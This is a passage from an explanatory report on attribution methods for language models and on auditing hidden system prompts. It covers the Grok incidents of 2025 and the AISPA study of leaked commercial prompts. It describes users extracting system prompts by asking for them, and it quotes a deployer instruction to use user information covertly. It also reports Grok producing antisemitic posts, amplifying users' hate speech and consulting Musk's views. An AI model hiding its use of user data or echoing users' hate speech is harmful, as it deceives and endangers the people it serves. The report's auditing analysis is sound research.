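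*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear means that if the model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. The paper considers someone trying to tell from the scores how changing one input would affect the output, for example whether the output would rise or fall.

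The paper treats this as a hypothesis test. Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly ruling the behaviour out. For any test based only on the attribution scores, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves.

The proof constructs a model for any combination of score and behaviour near the actual input. This is possible because the score also depends on what the model does far from that input, towards the baseline. Increasing a feature can therefore raise one model's output and lower another's, even though the feature gets the same score in both. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include such cases, a condition that neural networks generally meet and linear models do not.

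Since a worst case might never occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient at the actual input, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The researchers also criticise a clinical-trial study for inferring from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, because such scores don't justify that inference.

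Every input in this theorem can receive a score, so the theorem doesn't show that leaving out a channel is harmful. It does give reason to doubt that adding the missing channel would make the scores a reliable guide to what to change. The theorem also assumes that inputs have many possible values, so it doesn't apply to a system prompt that is simply present or absent. In that case, an auditor can read the effects of deletion directly from the table of eight results. But a brokerage that wanted to reword its instructions would face much the same difficulty as the theorem describes.

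Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. They calculate that roughly 20,000 queries to a sufficiently smooth model would test whether small changes to a group of ten features affect its output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

### Making every channel eligible

If holding channels fixed causes the problem, an auditor with enough access could vary all of them. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) partly does this for AI agents. It divides the whole record of a task into components that can each be scored, including the initial instructions, tool results, retrieved documents, memories and the agent's own earlier actions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computed exact Shapley values for five parts of an agent by running all 32 combinations of them. On one question-answering benchmark, planning had a negative score,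 and tool use accounted for 70% of the total credit when scores were added by absolute value.

Including every channel need not take too much computation, as long as the auditor scores each channel as a whole. The number of combinations doubles with each item scored, so the eight channels in an assistant's text input would need 256 combinations, or 25,600 requests at a hundred runs each. Scoring 30 sentences separately would take more than a billion combinations. Sampling can reduce the number of runs, and *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses it to score eight tools with about 130 runs instead of 256. *HarsanyiNet* computes exact values in a single run, but only for networks built for the purpose. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for scoring groups of related features together. A channel is a natural group, although a single score for the system prompt would not show which sentence was responsible.

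*AgentSHAP* also shows how easily a method that is practical to run can leave out a channel. Horovicz wants the scores to be "complete (accounting for all contribution)", but the method scores only tools and keeps the user's request in every run. When the request was to calculate (5+6)*3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. The calculator was needed only because of the request, which could not receive any credit. Horovicz says the method explains only tools, but someone who sees only a chart of the scores may not realize this.

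It is harder to decide what counts as an absent system prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, and for images they use a black image. The brokerage could delete its whole system prompt, delete only the sentence about Fund A, or substitute a generic prompt for a helpful assistant. Deleting everything also removes the rules about tone and what the assistant must never promise, so the score would combine the effects of those rules with the effect of the sentence about Fund A.

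Lu and colleagues show how much such choices matter when the components are agents. Where one agent directed the others, deleting agents concentrated the credit on a few indispensable roles (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even), whereas replacing the language model behind each agent spread it almost evenly (0.93). They conclude that an agent's importance depends on the intervention and is not a property of the agent itself. They also used a language model to predict what would happen without a given agent. On a planning task set in Minecraft, 30% to 52% of its predictions were wrong, mostly because it predicted success where the real system failed.

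Some combinations of inputs make little sense. The fact sheet is in the assistant's input because the customer's message led the software to search for it. If the auditor blanks the message and keeps the sheet, the model receives a fact sheet without the question that prompted it, a combination it may never have seen in training. If the auditor instead repeats the search with a blank message, the sheet disappears too, and part of its effect is counted in the message's score. Either procedure can be reasonable, but they give different scores. Even an attribution that covers all eight channels in the text still holds the training data fixed.

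## Cases from language-processing research: earlier words and partial inputs

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of an unscored channel before chat assistants became common. A translation model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on both the source sentence and the generated prefix, which here is the translation so far. Most early analyses scored only the source. The studies below, from 2020 to 2022, are dated because their models were much smaller than today's assistants and had a different design. But they measured both channels, so they show what source-only analyses missed.

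### The translation so far

Many researchers scored only the source because they wanted to know which source word each translated word corresponded to, and they compared their scores with alignments that people had marked by hand. The prefix is irrelevant to that question, but it matters a great deal when someone asks why a model wrote a fluent sentence unrelated to the source.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured both shares with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's score for its top-ranked next token and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides every unit's share among the units that fed into it, and nothing gets lost in the division. If the starting score counts as 1, then for every token

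source share + prefix share = 1

The source sentence accounts for the whole share of the first token's prediction, because there is no prefix yet. In an English–French model, the source's average share over 1,000 sentence pairs fell as the translation went on, and it dropped sharply at the final token, which marks the end of the sentence. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use, while the model has to do more to keep the sentence fluent.

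The researchers also gave the model prefixes from unrelated French sentences. The source's share dropped at every position, even when the random prefix was a single token. The share dropped less in a model that had been trained on scores for its own complete translations, which required it to continue from its own mistakes.

The exact shares depend on how negative contributions are treated. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions, after finding that the alternative gave unreasonable patterns in heat maps. Because they chose this rule partly by eye, the shares are safer to use for comparing conditions than as absolute amounts.

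*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) presents ALTI+, a method that calculates each token's share in a single prediction, not just average shares. It traces contributions layer by layer. Within a layer, each token's vector is a sum of pieces, one from each token that fed into it. The closer a piece is to the sum, the larger its share, and the shares add up to 1. ALTI+ then multiplies the shares along each path through the network and adds the products. For example, if a source word has a share of 0.5 in one vector, and that vector has a share of 0.4 in the next, this path contributes 0.2.

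Each layer that generates the translation receives information from the source through cross-attention, while a separate route carries forward what the layer already had from the prefix. Earlier researchers often displayed only the attention weights, which show how heavily the model weights each source token. In those maps, the source's end-of-sentence token often takes much of the weight. Ferrando and colleagues found that in almost every layer, the more attention this token received, the more information came from the prefix. Earlier work had found that the vectors this token supplies are close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing. Because attention weights must sum to one, the weight has to go somewhere even when the model uses little from the source. Someone reading a source-only map would conclude that the model was drawing on the end of the source sentence, when it was mostly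 drawing on the text it had already generated.

The evidence for this is a correlation with a plausible mechanism. The two methods also disagree about the token. Voita and colleagues found that it contributed more than any other source token, whereas ALTI+ showed almost no contribution from it in cross-attention. The models and language pairs differed, which may explain some of this. Scoring the prefix doesn't determine how much each source token contributed. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry, 2025) notes that simple averages of attention weights have proved unreliable for attributing a language model's output to earlier tokens.

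Ferrando and colleagues also caused hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unconnected to the source, by inserting an "unknown word" token into the prefix. They counted a case only if the normal translation scored at least 20 on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a human translation, and the disturbed one scored 3 or less. In these cases the source's share fell steeply. A source-only map whose scores always add up to 100% would hide that fall, because it would still distribute full credit over a sentence the model was making little use of. Because the researchers caused the hallucinations by disturbing the prefix, the experiment can't show that spontaneous ones arise in the same way.

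ALTI+ doesn't analyze the step that turns the last vector into word probabilities, so it can't explain why a model chose one word over another and would be little help with a complaint about Fund A and Fund B.

### The generated prefix in current models

Today's assistants process the prompt and their own earlier words as one text. A method that scores the whole input therefore scores those earlier words too, which makes a different mistake possible.

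Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with an Attribution Contract, which specifies five things. For the audit of the brokerage's assistant, had it used numerical scores, they might have been:

| Element | In the brokerage's case |
|---|---|
| The model score to explain | The log-probability of "Fund A" |
| What the analyst holds fixed | The system prompt and the words already written |
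| The output to explain | The words "Fund A" |
| The process of generation | One token after another |
| The features eligible for credit | Phrases in the customer's message |

Nguyen illustrates the difference with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the analyst holds those words fixed, the credit goes mainly to "black". Both maps are correct, but only the second shows where the meaning of "noir" came from.

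Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model, as it answered 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset in at most 16 tokens each. When every input token could receive credit, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of it on average, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to template tokens, which software adds to mark where the text starts and whose turn it is.

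Much of that 36% fell on the start-of-text token, which, like the end-of-sentence token in the translation models, can absorb weight without carrying content. An analyst might reasonably leave it out of a heat map. But the markers between turns do carry information, because they separate the system prompt from the user's message, and Nguyen's figure combines the two kinds. Leaving tokens out also enlarges everything that remains, if the analyst rescales the scores to 100%. Applied to Nguyen's averages, the arithmetic is:

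| | Everything shown | Template hidden | Template and prefix hidden | Only the question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 25% | 39% | 71% | 100% |
| System prompt | 10% | 16% | 29% | Hidden |
| Generated prefix | 29% | 45% | Hidden | Hidden |
| Template tokens | 36% | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The question's share nearly triples between the first column and the third, although nothing about the model has changed.

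Hiding a score after computing it only rescales the others, but recomputing the scores with the prefix held fixed can also change their order. When Nguyen did this, the new ranking of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one (1 would mean the same order), and a little under half of the top five tokens changed. Explaining the same token's probability instead of the raw score behind it, a choice few readers would notice, had a similarly large effect, with a correlation of 0.62.

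These figures come from one method on short answers. In the translation models, the prefix's share grew as the text got longer, so it may well be larger than 29% in a long answer, though this would need to be measured. The scores also failed to add up properly on this model, as described earlier, but they still carried some information. For 91% of the tokens Nguyen explained, removing tokens in the order of their scores affected the output more than removing them in random order.

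Nguyen worries about the self-attribution fallacy, in which someone sees most of the credit on the prefix and concludes that the prompt didn't matter. Suppose a model summarises a document and inserts a false fact. The attribution gives most of the credit to the summary's preceding words and little to the document. An engineer may conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error and adjust how the model picks its words, even though a confusing passage in the document caused it. The document was eligible for credit, so this is not silent omission. It received little partly because it had already influenced the words the model wrote first.

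Nguyen's remedy is to hold the prefix fixed and score only the document, but this misses whatever the document did by way of the words already written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover that part. They observe that many existing methods score each generated token against everything before it, set the scores on earlier generated tokens to zero, and add up the rest. Their method, CAGE, keeps those scores and passes them back to the prompt. Write w for the direct share that one token has in another. Then the total influence of a prompt token p on a generated token t is

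total(p → t) = w(p → t) + sum over earlier generated tokens g of [w(g → t) × total(p → g)]

Suppose the brokerage's assistant writes "Our recommended income fund is" and then "Fund A", and that 0.8 of the opening phrase, treated as one unit, comes from the system prompt and 0.2 from the customer's message. For "Fund A", the direct shares are 0.7 for the opening phrase, 0.1 for the system prompt and 0.2 for the message. If the phrase is left out, the message gets twice as much credit as the system prompt. CAGE passes the phrase's share back to its sources, so the system prompt gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 and the message gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34, which puts the system prompt first.

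Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and checked whether each relevant sentence got a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, and the largest gain raised the proportion of relevant sentences that passed from 0.20 to 0.46. The best combination of model and method reached only 0.64. The test also assumes that every relevant sentence deserves about the same credit, which need not be true of a real problem. They also removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the answer's probability dropped. CAGE did better in all 80 of these comparisons, though sometimes by very little. They did not compare CAGE with methods such as ContextCite, which fit a simple model to many reruns.

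CAGE discards negative scores and makes the shares behind each token add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing either rule made the results much worse, but both rules can hide influences from an auditor. An instruction that made "Fund A" less likely would get no score. Since every share eventually goes back to the prompt, the prompt always gets 100% of the credit, even if the model recommends Fund A because of its fine-tuning.

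### What attribution tools score by default

Few analysts write these methods themselves, so a library's default settings often determine which tokens are eligible. Two widely known open-source libraries, Inseq and Captum, treat the prefix differently.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) recommends including the prefix in most cases. It gives the example of a model that answers "yes" and then stops, where the word "yes" makes stopping likely. According to the Inseq guide, however, the library leaves the prefix out for translation-type models, which read the source separately, unless the user turns on a setting called attribute_target. The default display then rescales the scores for each generated token to add up to one, so the source tokens appear to account fully for that token, as in the older source-only maps. For models that read one continuous text, including most current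 assistants, Inseq always scores the prefix.

Captum, a library from Meta, does the reverse for such models. Its source code keeps the earlier output tokens in the model's input but returns no scores for them. With gradient-based methods, it removes their scores before returning the results. This contradicts Nguyen, who lists Captum among the tools that normally make the prefix eligible for scores. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how users can choose words or segments of the prompt and measure their effect on the output. The library's current reference page, *LLM Attribution Classes*, describes the input as the prompt "for which attributions are computed", which is accurate but easy to overlook.

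Captum's official tutorial, *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, further limits which parts of the input can receive a score. It skips the start-of-text token and, in the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", scores only the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. In the results that Miglani and colleagues give for this example, "Palm Coast" has the highest score for golf. The words "personal interests include" have no score, although without them the model would have little reason to list hobbies. Scoring only these details is a sensible way to study what a model associates with a city or a job, and the tutorial prints the template. But as with Horovicz's scores for tools, the chart alone would not show that the request for interests could not receive a score.

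### Tests with part of the input missing

Another line of research removes a whole part of the input and tests whether the rest is enough to get the right answer. The best-known results are on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, one dataset labels "Animals are running" as implying "Animals are outdoors". It should not be possible to choose the right label reliably from the hypothesis alone.

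Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. On six of ten datasets, these models beat the strategy of always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset popular at the time, their accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for that strategy. On another dataset, they beat the best published system that used both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues independently reached 67.0% on SNLI the same year with a simpler model. The models could do this on SNLI because the crowdworkers who wrote its hypotheses, one per label for each photo caption, tended to use certain words for certain labels.

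These models are obsolete, but researchers still use the test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to diagnose such patterns and reduce their effect in training.

A successful partial-input test is evidence that, in that dataset, the remaining part of the input contains clues to the answer. It doesn't establish whether a model given the full input uses those clues, a question that *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with raising in 2022. A similar problem arises in translation. To measure the source text's influence, researchers had trained a second decoder, the part of the network that writes the translation, without access to the source, and compared its predictions with the main decoder's. Voita and colleagues objected that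 even if the second decoder can make predictions without the source, the main decoder may not be doing so.

An auditor could make the same mistake with the brokerage's assistant. Suppose the auditor collects thousands of conversations and trains a small classifier to predict from the customer's message whether the assistant recommended Fund A. If the classifier is almost perfect, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the system prompt was unimportant. The classifier can be that accurate without the brokerage's sentence as an input because the sentence was the same in every conversation.

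A failed test is even weaker evidence. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to demonstrate this. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the pair of code words gave away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
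| Premise has C | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
| Premise has E | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis can learn nothing from it. But a model given both can label every pair correctly without understanding English. Testing each sentence alone would therefore miss the flaw in this dataset.

Feng and colleagues found a natural case in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the examples it had failed. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". No person could infer a contradiction from that noun and the hypothesis. But in the training data, children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it, and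 crowdworkers had contradicted those captions by writing that the child was crying.

The brokerage's system prompt would fail a partial-input test for the same reason, since it has an effect only in combination with a customer's message.

Researchers have recently applied partial-input tests to benchmarks that ask which step caused an AI agent to fail a task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use only a step's position. On one benchmark, replaying the task could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the official answer was set by convention, usually as the step where the agent gave up, so a rule that always chose the last step was almost always right. When the researchers kept only the confirmed cases, position was hardly better than chance. A method could therefore score well on the full benchmark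 without identifying what caused the failures.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also tests whether the language models that judge such failures follow these cues. It edits the record of a task to move one cue while leaving the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue. This avoids the weakness of the hypothesis-only test, which examines a substitute trained on only part of the input instead of the model in question.

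## System prompts as an unseen influence

Researchers who study translation models can see the whole input and vary any part of it. With a commercial assistant, each company involved may have only some of the instructions, and an outsider usually has none.

### Layers of instructions

*Position is Power* uses a cooking assistant to illustrate how prompts are layered. The model developer's prompt sets up a helpful assistant, and the deployer's prompt adds that it should provide healthy recipes. When the user asks what to cook, they get a healthy recipe without having asked for one.

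This layering makes faults hard to trace. If the assistant starts to treat one group of people worse, the deployer cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier layer or the two together. Deleting the deployer's prompt would only partly answer this, because the developer's layer would stay the same.

A hidden system prompt can also distort ordinary measurements. OpenAI's hidden messages may contain more than the date that disrupted one developer's tests. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison, who collects notes on such prompts in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, found that GPT-5 was also receiving the date this way. Another user got the model to print what looks like the whole hidden text, which set the default answer length at 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was accurate. If it is, anyone who compared the brevity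 of GPT-5 and other models was partly measuring OpenAI's setting.

### The same fact in two places

Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues tested whether it matters if a fact about the user is in the system prompt or in the user's message. They used six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all from 2024 and long since superseded. The facts were 50 descriptors, such as "socialist" or "union leader", drawn largely from the categories that European data-protection law treats as especially sensitive.

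In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, which makes 2,500 descriptions per placement. A classifier then scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. The measure of bias was how far a group's description depended on who was reading it:

bias = average over described groups of [highest negative score for any audience − lowest negative score for any audience]

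The researchers subtracted the bias they found with the user's message from the bias they found with the system prompt:

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

In five of the six models, the descriptions varied more with the audience when the system prompt named it, and the larger model in each pair showed the larger difference. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference, although the paper elsewhere describes the effect as consistent across all models. When the researchers replaced the audience label with hints about what the person likes, does and values, the difference fell to 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was slightly negative for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

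When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" and so keep workers exploited. When the reader's own message included this identity instead, the model described centrists as people who take ideas from both left and right.

But the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message read "I am", followed by the label. The system prompt identified the person and then asked the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A description with a socialist slant arguably follows that instruction. The figures therefore reflect the combined effect of the placement and the instruction. A cleaner test of position would put identical words in both places.

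The combined effect may matter more for an audit, because a deployer who puts a customer's profile in the system prompt usually wants the model to adapt to it. Typing "I am a socialist" into the chat does not test a product that takes the customer's politics from a stored profile and instructs the model to adapt.

In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant, by priority in each of 40 scenarios. Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 when the rankings agree completely. Explicit labels moved the rankings further from a baseline without any personal information when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message, except in Claude 3.5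 Haiku. Overall, though, the rankings differed from the baseline by similar amounts for the two placements.

The researchers then compared the two placements directly and found disagreements that the comparisons with the baseline had hidden. For example, suppose the baseline order is A, B, C, D. The system prompt swaps the first two patients, and the user's message swaps the last two. Each new ranking keeps five of the six pairs in the baseline order, so its τ with the baseline is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The two new rankings differ from each other on two pairs, so the τ between them is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Someone who looked only at distance from the baseline would conclude that the placement made no difference, even though it changes which patient comes first.

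### What deployers write

That experiment used prompts the researchers had written themselves. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the prompts of 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. A language model picked out passages that might protect users or work against them, six trained annotators screened these passages, and three experts decided the final labels. A passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed.

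The headline figure is 3,249 instructions, but the final dataset has 1,818 distinct passages. These carry 2,420 labels because one passage can bear on several of the eight topics, such as privacy and truthfulness. About 3% of the labels (74) are for problematic instructions, but these come from 34 of the 88 products (39%). The share of products with at least one problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 29% in the last.

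One product's system prompt forbade the model to reveal that it was using the user's information and instructed it to "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation". This is close to instructing the model to leave an input out of its explanations without saying so.

Lin and colleagues judged the wording of the prompts, not their effects, so an instruction the model ignores counts as much as one it follows. They also excluded instructions the product needed to do its basic job. Under that rule, an instruction to promote Fund A might be excluded if the assistant existed mainly to sell the brokerage's own funds.

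Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six public GitHub collections of leaked or disclosed prompts, not directly from the companies. The maintainers reported that they extract a prompt several times in separate chats to check that the model is not inventing it. Repetition is good evidence against random invention, but it would not detect a passage that the model leaves out every time.

Lin and colleagues also compared the collections with one another and found a second copy of the prompt for 50 of the 88 products. The overlap exceeded 70% for 22 of these, and eight were nearly identical. A poor match does not necessarily mean a copy is forged, because companies revise their prompts and collectors save different parts of them. For instance, the copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt the researchers audited had 102,000 characters, while another collection's copy had 237,000 because it included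 full tool definitions.

A company's own publication is a better check. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison found that a leaked copy began with the material Anthropic had published. But many companies publish nothing, and the collections probably favour products whose prompts are easy to extract. The 39% figure therefore describes these 88 prompts and may be too high or too low for commercial products in general.

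Failed attempts to extract a system prompt can also mislead. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a chatbot from xAI, for its system prompt and got nothing. When asked whether its instructions forbade it to answer, it replied "Yes". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison first reported this as deliberate secrecy, then added that the interface might have failed to display the formatting tags in the prompt.

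### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. In May 2025 it began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes, according to PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub from then on.

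The cause was easy to suspect because a question about baseball could not explain such an answer. If the same line had only slanted Grok's answers to questions about South African politics, people might well have attributed the slant to the wording of the questions.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The next day Musk attributed this to users' messages, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Others read the system prompt that xAI had published. Over the weekend before the posts, xAI had added a line encouraging Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as long as it could substantiate them. Czopek linked the posts to this change, and Willison (2025) included the same line in a best guess at the cause.

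On 12 July xAI gave a different account, blaming an update late on 7 July to an "upstream code path", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the update was active for 16 hours. To find the instructions responsible, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time. It identified three lines, which Willison reproduces. They instructed Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread.

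Willison found that the line about blunt speech does not appear in xAI's published prompt history, which the company was updating by hand. Careful readers had settled on the wrong line because it was the most suspicious one they could see. Musk's explanation was partly true, since the instructions worked by making Grok follow its users. But he attributed the joint effect of the instructions and the users' messages to the messages alone, as the brokerage's auditor did.

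xAI's statement is not conclusive either, since the company is an interested party. The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small prompt change could not alter the behavior of other companies' models so much. If he is right, xAI's training of Grok was also part of the cause. Engadget also reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting, which an instruction to match the user's tone does not readily explain.

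Grok 4 came out the same month, on 9 July. When asked for one word on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Hidden instructions were probably not the cause, though they were the obvious explanation. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reports that the behaviour surprised some experts, and eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that the news agency AFP found it occurred only with certain questions.

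Willison (2025) reproduced the search for Musk's views in *Grok* on the first attempt, then asked for the system prompt, which the chatbot readily printed. It contained no instruction to consult Musk. For controversial questions, it instructed the model to find sources representing all sides. Willison also obtained the instructions for the search tool, which did not mention Musk. The system prompt identified the model as built by xAI, and Willison's best guess was that the model connected xAI with its owner, Musk, and so searched for his opinion when asked for its own. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model produced a long comparison without searching for Musk's views, though he tried this only once.

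On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, which Willison quotes, and added a line to the prompt requiring answers based on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Even if the new line stops the searches, that would not prove the old prompt caused them, because an instruction can suppress a habit the model acquired in training. The sentence identifying the model as xAI's may have contributed, which could be tested by removing it and asking again. An auditor who assumed that any odd behaviour must come from a hidden instruction would have been wrong here.

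### What published prompts leave out

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude chat apps since July 2024. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Willison calls Anthropic the only major AI lab to do this for its chat systems, although xAI promised in 2025 to publish its own.

Published system prompts can show auditors where a model got its information. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August 2026, includes a notice about US export controls that made Anthropic suspend two other models in June. In it, Anthropic gives the dates, tells the model to describe the events matter-of-factly, and links to its own statement. The events are more recent than the model's training data, so without the published prompt, an auditor might have thought the model's account came from a web search rather than from Anthropic.

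But the published system prompts are incomplete. In May 2025 Willison noticed that the ones for Claude 4 left out the descriptions of the model's tools. A leaked copy contained 6,471 tokens of instructions for the search tool alone. They covered when to search and how many times, and limited Claude to one quotation of fewer than 15 words per response. Someone investigating why Claude quotes so little from the pages it reads would need the leaked text. The tool descriptions were still missing in April 2026, when Willison asked Claude to list its tools and it named 23, including one for searching past conversations.

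Anthropic now discloses some of the limits of its published prompts on its *System prompts* page. For current models, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions, and updates to the prompt do not apply to the API. Even with these disclosures, an auditor cannot use the published prompt to explain an answer that Claude gave after searching the web.

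### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping system prompts private. Lin and colleagues, who want more oversight, accept that secrecy can protect a product from attackers and safeguard its design choices. Someone who knows the exact wording of a safeguard can look for a request that gets around it. A prompt may also make up most of a product. ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it, is built from instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other specialists. A competitor with the text could copy much of that work in minutes.

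System prompts often do not stay secret, which weakens the argument for withholding them. Willison got OpenAI's study-mode prompt by asking for it, and several differently worded requests produced the same text. Willison thinks OpenAI has mostly stopped hiding its prompts. But a company that has kept its prompt private may still lose something by disclosing it.

Lin and colleagues cite a survey by Neumann, Pi and Singh in which nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts. Publishing the prompts would help those users less than they may hope, because few customers would read a whole prompt before asking an AI about their savings. By the end of 2025, the average prompt in Lin and colleagues' collection had more than 30,000 characters.

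Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts confidentially to independent auditors before release, and that the public learn only whether each prompt passed. A version of this would suit the brokerage. An auditor could report that one instruction favours Fund A and that removing it changes the recommendation, while keeping the rest of the prompt private.

A review before release would have missed the Grok incidents of May and 8 July, because both followed changes to a product already in use. Reading a prompt is not enough either. A reviewer would probably have flagged the line about not being afraid to offend, but the request to reply like a human and keep things engaging looks harmless, and xAI identified it only by running tests.

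## Testing a model and drawing conclusions about a product

An auditor who cannot see a product's system prompt can often rent the model underneath it. Developers sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. Researchers run most of their tests this way, and readers often take the results as facts about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the chat products that the public uses. Written out, the reasoning is:

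1. Through the API, the model behaved in a certain way.
2. The chat product runs the same model.
3. Nothing the product adds changes that behaviour.
4. So the chat product behaves that way too.

Reports seldom state the third premise, which covers the many layers a product can add to a model. A chat product may add a system prompt, stored memory and search results. It may also choose which model answers, a step called routing, and use a filter to block or replace the answer. A bare API request skips most of these layers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) concludes that organisations relying on tests run this way cannot know whether the system their users meet is as accurate as the one tested, draws on the same sources or applies its safety mechanisms as consistently.

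### The same questions by two routes

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares seven chat systems with the closest API version of each, using identical questions. The systems were two versions of ChatGPT, three versions of Claude and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from nine benchmarks on subjects such as school mathematics, common sense, factual knowledge and social bias.

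The researchers ran every question five times by each route between March and May 2026. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then sent the question to all of them within seconds, so that a model update could not fall between the two answers. They switched off memory and personalisation. They also switched off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini had no such switch, so they asked it not to search.

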